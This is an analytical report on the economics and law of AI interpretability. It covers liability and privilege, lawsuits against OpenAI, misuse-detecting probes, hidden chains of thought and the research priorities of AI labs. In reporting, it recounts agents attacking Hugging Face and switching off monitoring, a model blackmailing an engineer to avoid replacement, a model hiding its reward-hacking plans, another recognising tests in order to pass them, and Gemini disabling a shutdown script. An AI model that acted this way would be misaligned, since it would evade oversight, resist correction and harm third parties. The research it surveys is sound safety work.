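If these accounts are right, Meta responded to being sued over what it knew by finding out less, or at least by writing less down. But they don't show that Meta would have avoided the lawsuits if it had known less. TikTok, Snap and YouTube are defendants in the same group of cases, even though leaks had not made their research nearly as well known.

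### Investigations that leave no report

After a cyberattack, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. Its insurer often pays, and a lawyer often directs the work so that the company can claim legal privilege over the results. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on the theft of data about roughly 100 million Americans, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

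Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied the effects of such rulings in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), through more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. They found that lawyers commonly restricted who could see the findings and told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all. A company could therefore pay for an investigation without receiving written advice on preventing the next attack. Insurers could have compared hundreds of attacks to learn which defences worked, but they often didn't see the findings.

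This may be the closest precedent for AI incidents. A developer whose agent causes damage will want to know why, and interpretability could help, but its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes the answer down. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. That would give companies a financial reason to finish the investigation, although a victim's lawyers might then try to obtain the report.

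### When ignorance is no defence

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each lost a coal barge in a gale while towing from Virginia to New York. Neither had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

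A developer therefore can't escape a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors don't examine their models either. But a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a forecast would plainly have helped. A probe that detects harmful requests comes reasonably close to being that cheap, reliable and useful, but circuit tracing is still too slow and unreliable. As methods improve, courts could expect developers to use more of them.

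Criminal courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the truth as though they had known it. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes "in a state of obliviousness". The rule normally applies only if the person already suspected something, so it would cover an executive who cancelled a study after seeing worrying early results, but not one who never thought of commissioning it.

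American courts will probably judge most AI companies by a negligence standard. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that plaintiffs may not need to know how the model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong with the car.

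Heavy liability could also make companies more cautious about all research. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) mentions a study that found low to moderate liability encouraged research and development, and only very high liability discouraged it. The finding concerned older industries and research in general, but it is a reason to doubt that every increase in liability will drive developers away from studying their models.

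### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. The directive also makes defect and causation easier to prove.

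Suppose the retinal model from the earlier example misses a patient's eye disease and she loses her sight. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under the directive's preamble, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, which will be easier for a developer that understands its model.

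A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This protects a developer from liability for flaws that no existing method could reveal. But failing to look doesn't help a developer, because the standard in the preamble is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. If a published interpretability method would have exposed the flaw, the developer can't use this defence, even if it never tried the method. Developers might hesitate to publish new methods, since each one could narrow their own defence. Countries that meet certain conditions may also remove the defence for particular types of product.

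The directive would not help the woman whose home loan the bank refused, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. European developers therefore still face little pressure from the directive over the scattered harms that are hardest to trace.

### The suits against OpenAI

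On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the site over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

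Bonta uses OpenAI's own research against it, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He cites its disclosure that agents working inside the company could switch off monitoring, and a later paper that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

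The complaint also faults OpenAI for secrecy, so other developers would not necessarily be safer if they withheld such findings, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. That gap supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled people. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted only one violation for each undisclosed incident, the total would be roughly $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

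Ignorance probably would not have helped OpenAI here. Hugging Face would still have suffered the attack, and California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A company that had never studied its agents could face the same argument, and its failure to study them could count as further evidence of carelessness.

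PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, relies on both negligence and strict liability, among other claims. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of disregarding repeated warnings from experts, including some of its own. Those warnings could help prove negligence because they concern what OpenAI knew. They would matter much less to strict liability, under which OpenAI might have to pay even if nobody had warned it. None of these allegations is a court finding.

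### Whether AI developers have chosen not to look

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has avoided interpretability research for fear of liability. If the allegations against OpenAI are true, the company found problems and didn't tell the public about all of them. That would be serious, but it is close to the opposite of refusing to investigate.

Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which it was told that a new system would replace it. Anthropic's researchers have shown that Claude's description of its own arithmetic was wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed controls and compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's.

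Such disclosures count against the idea that fear of lawsuits governs everything developers study, but they don't show that it has no influence. No one could sue over blackmail in an invented office, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. A better test is whether developers look for flaws that could identify actual victims, such as a tendency to refuse Hispanic loan applicants. Anthropic did something like this in 2023, when it published tests of Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans, and reported that the model sometimes treated people differently because of their race, sex or age. However, the applicants were hypothetical, and the tests changed the facts given to the model without examining its internals.

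The lack of direct evidence also offers limited reassurance, because the public learned about Meta's research only through a leak and years of litigation, and AI developers have faced major lawsuits for a much shorter time. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. If those documents included an instruction not to run a probe, or to send unwelcome results only to lawyers, critics would have the evidence they now lack. Until such evidence appears, the ordinary explanations for a small interpretability budget, such as immature methods and benefits that go to rivals, are better supported than strategic ignorance.

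### Reporting without punishment

Aviation offers a way to share bad news without punishing the people who report it. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send NASA confidential reports of dangerous mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before publishing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

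Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to run a similar database for AI. Reporting would be voluntary and anonymous, except that companies would have to disclose severe incidents, as American companies must already disclose major cyberattacks to investors. This division seems sensible, because engineers could learn from minor failures that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and no company could use anonymity to hide a severe one.

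Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but very few leading developers. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A detailed account of a flaw in a frontier model could easily reveal which company built the model, and an account vague enough to hide the company might be useless to other researchers.

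Protecting reports also gives developers little reason to look for unknown flaws. In the example of the $1 million study, a developer liable only for known flaws pays nothing if it doesn't look, and a promise to keep its report confidential would not change that. If the law also excused the developer from liability for any flaw it reported, the developer could pay for the study, report the flaw and skip the $3 million repair, while the public suffered $50 million of harm. The law should protect the report without excusing the failure to fix the flaw. A similar American law from 2005 protects the safety analyses that hospitals share with specialist organisations, but patients can still use their medical records in court.

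To encourage the study itself, the law would have to increase companies' liability for not knowing. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes that liability rules should require companies to investigate rigorously any widespread harms they may be causing and have deliberately avoided learning about. For AI, a court might start with inexpensive checks that already work, such as changing an applicant's address and rerunning the application. A developer that had to do such checks anyway would no longer have a reason to avoid learning the results, and confidential reporting would then give it less reason to keep them from other developers.

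## Which explanations companies profit from, and which they profit from withholding

Companies already pay for some explanations of their models because these cut costs or win customers. They withhold others, often because rivals could use them. A woman whose bank refused her a home loan buys nothing from the model's developer, so she gets an explanation only if the law requires one or someone else has a reason to pay for it.

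### Catching misuse cheaply

The clearest commercial success of interpretability so far is the probe, which developers use to catch people asking a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can instead have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the cost of serving a customer if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it reads numbers the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small language model needs about 8 billion.

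A system built at Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange while Claude is still writing. If the score is high, a language model trained to spot dangerous content also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two results. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get past the system, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

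An earlier version of the filter, which Anthropic described in 2025, added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of requests. The new one needs about 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor. If the predecessor still added 23%, the filter's annual cost to a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would fall from $230 million to about $8 million.

Google DeepMind has put similar probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is harder because a question about attacking a computer can look very much like one about defending it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared the chosen probe with a language model that read the same requests.

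| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

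The probe did much worse on the last two kinds of attack, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash only for doubtful ones led to fewer errors overall than using Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because one harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of words. The chosen probe instead scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

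When setting the probe's sensitivity, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is sensible for a product whose users are nearly all harmless, since a filter that stopped 1% of them would annoy far more people than it caught. For a probe used in lending, somebody would have to choose different weights with applicants in mind, because a wrongly refused applicant may lose a home, while a Gemini user loses one answer to a false alarm.

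In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection AI reported even better results with a probe for its Beam model, which caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set both the probe and the language model to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced its output by only 0.6%, but this required an extra processor, which the company also has to pay for. A language model labelled the passages, so the 93.1% partly measures how well the probe agrees with that model.

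Alfano and colleagues adapted a training method from Anthropic's paper and tested a design similar to one of DeepMind's. Economists would expect this spillover, and the companies published anyway. They may not have given away much, because each probe works only on the model it was trained for, and a rival still has to collect its own examples. Companies share finished tools less readily. The Reflection team notes that other researchers had already described a way to run probes inside the software that serves a model, but had not released it.

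A misuse probe flags conversations that resemble the harmful examples it was trained on, so that the developer can step in, but it doesn't explain why the model gave any particular answer. It can protect the developer from a scandal by helping to block requests for help with weapons. The developer has less reason to build a probe that detects whether a loan model tracks the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods, because finding that it does could help somebody sue the developer.

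### Finding out why a product misbehaves

Developers also profit from an explanation if it makes a fault cheaper to fix. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in these models. Turning the feature up or down changed how the models behaved, and retraining them on a few hundred harmless examples largely corrected them. A company that lets customers retrain its models could monitor such a feature for early signs of the problem.

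But a developer can often find the cause of a problem without looking inside the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company reviewed what it had changed and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That was enough to plan a fix, although it did not reveal what the signal had changed inside the model.

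Commercial debugging starts with the faults that customers notice and tends to stop once the product works again. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, but a loan applicant sees only her own decision letter, which makes a fault in the lending model harder to notice.

### Selling explanations

In 2025 Amodei told rival companies that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He said that any competitor that disliked the idea should invest more in interpretability too. He gave mortgages as an example of a market where opaque models can't be used, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

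The mortgage market is less closed to AI than Amodei suggested, since many lenders already use it, though some may use it only for paperwork. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, but a lender can still give an approximate explanation if it expects nobody to check. The commercial advantage Amodei hopes for therefore depends a good deal on enforcement. If inspectors regularly tested refusal letters, a bank would pay more for a model whose reasons it could verify.

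Some banks have their own financial reasons to understand models. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, the Barclays analysts whom Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed, published a 2025 paper that applied mechanistic interpretability to financial tasks such as judging whether a piece of news is good or bad for a company. A bank that loses money when a model misreads the news has a strong reason to learn why. It has less reason to investigate when a model wrongly refuses a borrower, because it bears little of the cost.

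Start-ups sell interpretability to companies that lack their own specialists. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It has helped Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, build probes that detect personal information in messages to its AI systems. It has also worked with the biotechnology company Prima Mente on a model for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA from blood samples, and found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments. That explanation is itself valuable because it gives scientists something to test in patients.

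Guide Labs offers something closer to what the loan applicant needs. It promotes Steerling, the model that links its output to named concepts, for uses that include lending, where a model should consider an applicant's finances and ignore race. But the company had raised only about $9 million by the time it released Steerling in February 2026.

Even Goodfire's $150 million is small by the industry's standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, which is nearly a thousand times as much. Investment is also weak evidence that many companies pay for interpretability now, since it shows only that some people expect companies to do so eventually.

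A developer can also profit from interpretability through its reputation. A bank that can't judge a model's safety may still prefer a company that publishes serious research on the subject. The disclosure rules that Amodei favours could strengthen this effect. But being known for caution can also lose a company money. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

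### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought and withheld the full text. OpenAI said it did this because it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, thought a summary made for a better product, and wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

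The argument about monitoring has merit. Keeping the model's reasoning hidden from users removes some of the pressure on OpenAI to train it to reason politely, and a model trained that way might learn to conceal what it is doing. OpenAI later found evidence of this. When researchers penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

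Companies also have a real competitive reason to withhold their models' reasoning. In early 2025, a group led by Stanford researchers collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models and used them to train an open model from Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. If so little text can improve a rival's model this much, a developer that shows its model's reasoning in full gives away something valuable.

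Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but three months later it began summarising the longer chains of thought of its Claude 4 models and told customers who wanted the raw text to contact its sales team. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month, and developers complained that they could no longer see where their programs had gone wrong. Companies with closed models have usually provided summaries since then, though anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read everything it writes.

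If the bank uses a closed model, it normally pays for every token of hidden reasoning, but it can read only one model's summary of another model's account of its own reasoning. The summary might leave out a sentence about the applicant's address. The bank also can't test the original reasoning by altering its steps.

None of the three reasons for hiding the text from the public justifies hiding it from everybody. A developer could keep the raw reasoning behind important decisions for a few years and show it to a court or regulator in confidence. Rivals would learn nothing, and the developer would not have to make the text presentable. However, the developer would be preserving evidence that somebody might use against it.

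### Trade secrets and outside researchers

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that let outsiders examine its model freely could lose that protection as well as its lead over competitors. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition and safety. The safety argument has some merit, since anyone who obtained a model's parameters could remove its safeguards.

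Outsiders studying a closed model can usually find out that an address affects its output, but they can't build a probe or trace a circuit to learn why. Developers' terms of use also commonly forbid reverse engineering, and a researcher whose tests resemble an attack may lose her account. In 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

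Developers give some outsiders conditional access. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read GPT-5's raw reasoning before the model's release in August 2025. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Access on these terms is much better than none, but a company that can veto a report can remove a trade secret or an embarrassing finding, and readers can't tell which it removed.

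An expert witness for the loan applicant would probably get less access than METR did. Developers invite evaluators to look for catastrophic risks partly because the results help them decide whether to release a model. They get no similar benefit from letting an expert check whether the reasons in a customer's refusal letter were true.

### What lawmakers and investors hear

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI companies, gave written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying language models. It said that people who want safety rules often describe AI models as black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This was false, as sparse autoencoders were then just beginning to produce readable features from very small language models. Two years later Amodei wrote that outsiders are often "surprised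 and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and that they are right to be concerned.

The firm was arguing against restrictions on open models. If researchers could already explain these models, lawmakers would have one less reason to demand checks before release. The firm also confused access with understanding, since anyone can download an open model's parameters without learning why it gives the answers it does.

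Andreessen Horowitz took little legal risk by overstating how well people understand AI models, because nobody can sue over evidence that a parliamentary committee has accepted. But if a company selling shares to the American public leaves an important fact out of its registration statement, investors who lose money can sue, and the company may have to pay even if the omission was an honest mistake.

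Anthropic filed such a document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. In it, the company tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that its models could do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can check it, and that their capabilities could outrun its safety measures.

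These warnings contradict the idea that the problem is solved, and they come from a company that is unusually well placed to know. But they also carry little risk for Anthropic, because a company can protect itself by listing everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Investors can't learn from "may decline" how well Anthropic can measure alignment now or how far that ability has already fallen. A figure, such as the share of planted flaws that its investigators found in each recent model, would be far more informative but much riskier to publish.

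Mills calls the document unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both views are reasonable. Few companies have told investors that their technology might threaten humanity, but Anthropic's chief executive has described the danger more vividly elsewhere, and investors may not want to hear that safety will cost them money.

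The filing is also written for potential investors. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everybody else. A loan applicant would find little in Anthropic's filing about how often Claude treats people differently because of where they live.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". If the bank used Claude, the applicant could well be one of those people. However, under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so she could not sue simply as an applicant.

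### What the applicant can expect from this market

A bank that wants documentation before it buys a model can usually get it, because the developer wants the sale. The model's own explanations of its decisions are also plentiful because they cost almost nothing extra to produce, though the bank may see only a summary. Developers pay for research into parts of the model's mechanism when understanding them helps stop misuse or fix a product. No company sells a complete account of the mechanism, and nobody could produce one.

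A true account of one refusal is at least partly feasible, but the person who wants it most isn't a customer. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, and a specialist with access to the model's internals charges $2,000 to investigate each refusal. Investigating them all would cost $20 million. The bank might pay $400,000 to have a sample of 200 checked if it expected the results to save it from a larger penalty. It would then know roughly how often its letters gave a false reason. Our applicant would have a 2% chance of being in the sample, and if she were, the bank would still be under no commercial pressure to show her the findings.

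But the bank could rerun her file with a few facts changed for perhaps a dollar, so cost can't be the whole explanation. The bank gains little by doing this unless a regulator might ask for the result, and it could find that it has to name her neighbourhood in the letter.

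## What AI companies have put into interpretability research

A company can profit from interpretability and still spend little on it. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't regularly publish how much money, staff or computing power they devote to it, so outsiders have to rely on scattered headcounts, counts of published papers, and what the research teams write about their plans. The plans are the most informative, because teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently explained why a full account of how models work is no longer their main aim.

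### Money, people and computing

The few known headcounts come from incidental details in publications. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey had five members. That team was only part of Anthropic's effort, since one paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), has 20 authors, all at Anthropic. But an author list doesn't show how long each person worked on the project.

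Estimates for the whole field are even rougher. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff applied simple interpretability tools to specific safety problems. This is probably not a careful count, since the review's list of people in this area includes Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. If each person cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $30–60 million a year.

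The best-known public commitment was OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI. Interpretability was one part of the plan. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised share, and Jan Leike, its former co-leader, said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, outsiders would not have known how much went to interpretability.

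### What paper counts can show

Published papers are easier to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from one of OpenAI's models, the researchers used titles and abstracts to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. For some totals, they divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

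| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 15% | 12% |
| Generative AI papers, adjusted for shared authorship | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

The companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers than the universities did to safety and reliability, a category that covers much more than interpretability. Other researchers also cited the companies' work far more often.

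Strauss and colleagues are more worried about which safety problems the companies study. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and that only universities still studied bias. On this evidence, our applicant would have to rely on university research to find out whether a lending model treats applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods differently. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as finance, medicine, persuasion and misinformation.

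Strauss and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives explain this gap, since companies may avoid research that could hurt sales or invite regulation. That is plausible, but the figure for universities, which have no models to sell, was only 6%. Lack of access may matter as much, because the companies hold the records of how customers use their models and share few of them.

These findings may not support critics who want more interpretability research. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of misplaced priorities, partly because it announced work on its models' internals while documenting that criminals were already using Claude to commit recruitment fraud and develop malware. They want companies to do more research on what happens after a model is released, and a company could staff that research by moving people out of interpretability.

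An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), covered only research on making models safe before release. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also named three approaches that companies had little reason to pursue: safety problems involving several AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and deliberately flawed models built for study. Interpretability was not among the three. Their forecast about flawed models now looks wrong, because companies often plant flaws in models to test their own investigators.

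Paper counts like these are a weak measure of spending. One company could pay ten people $5 million to run small experiments and publish 20 papers, while another could spend $100 million examining its largest model and publish only one.

The results also depend on how researchers count. Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of Anthropic's are very short. Its list for late 2025 includes a brief note on "harm pressure" and a full study of whether models can introspect, which a simple count would treat as equal. Strauss and colleagues excluded the system cards that companies publish with new models, though these can contain serious interpretability work. Adjusting for shared authorship can also hide a company's contribution. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has more than 25 authors, three of them at Anthropic, so Anthropic would get credit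 for roughly a tenth of a paper. No count can include research that companies keep private, and Strauss and colleagues think this secrecy is becoming more common.

### Anthropic's early bet

Anthropic funded interpretability research before it had any obvious use. Chris Olah had already studied how models work internally at Google and OpenAI, and when he, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they made this research central to the company's direction. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said the research had "no commercial value" for about the first four years. He called understanding models a public good and said Anthropic had published all of its interpretability work so that others could benefit.

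This counts against the simplest version of the economic argument, that companies won't pay for research that mostly helps their rivals. But Amodei had reason to choose a flattering example, because the interviewer had just suggested that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's mission as marketing. Research can also benefit a company without producing anything to sell, for instance by attracting engineers who care about safety. And without a budget figure, the bet shows that Anthropic was willing to spend something, but not whether it spent enough.

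Anthropic's circumstances have changed since then. According to Fortune, Amodei said on a podcast that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. He was talking about Anthropic as a whole, not its interpretability team, but a company under that pressure might well ask its researchers for quicker results.

### Google DeepMind gives up on the whole mechanism

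On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead. The team now starts with a practical problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested. It then looks for a version of the problem it can measure on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. It usually drops exploratory projects that show no promise after about two weeks.

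Nanda said in a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that case studies had influenced his thinking. The announcement opens with one from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

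The researchers repaired a misleading safety check even though they had little idea how the model recognised a test. They had to consider whether the subtraction itself had caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues think it had not, but they call this an important possibility to rule out.

Their other main example needed no access to the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes Gemini disabled the shutdown program. This looked like self-preservation, so they read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

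This example also shows why counting interpretability researchers is hard. The people who ran the experiment belonged to a mechanistic interpretability team, but anyone who could read the model's reasoning and edit a prompt could have done the work. Nanda and colleagues accept that much of what they now do isn't traditional mechanistic interpretability. A company could therefore expand its interpretability team while doing less research on how models work.

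They give several reasons for the change. Models have become capable enough to show behaviour worth investigating, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. The older methods struggle with long chains of thought and with agents that use tools. The team was also disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards full reverse-engineering. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it was wrong to judge them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity instead of by whether they helped with a real task. On such tasks, simpler methods often did better, as in the earlier comparison with probes. The researchers are also sceptical of models designed to be interpretable, because they see no sign that such models will become cheap enough at the frontier.

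Some readers objected that important discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning. One asked how Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what use their theories would be, especially if they had considered only ideas likely to prove useful within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks the field already has plenty of them. Newton and Darwin are also the famous successes, and the many curious people who spent years on ideas that led nowhere are mostly forgotten.

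The change matters for the argument about under-investment even if the researchers' motives are good. A general theory of how networks work would help every developer, while a tool that repairs one company's safety tests helps that company immediately. A team that moves from theory to such tools gets closer to the work its employer would have wanted to pay for anyway.

### Anthropic's new priorities and its goal for 2027

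A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down, and on finding out why models misbehave. It still does some basic research, including on how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations.

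Lindsey's first reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their steps down, which the UK AI Security Institute also found. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers will therefore need to look inside their models for warning signs.

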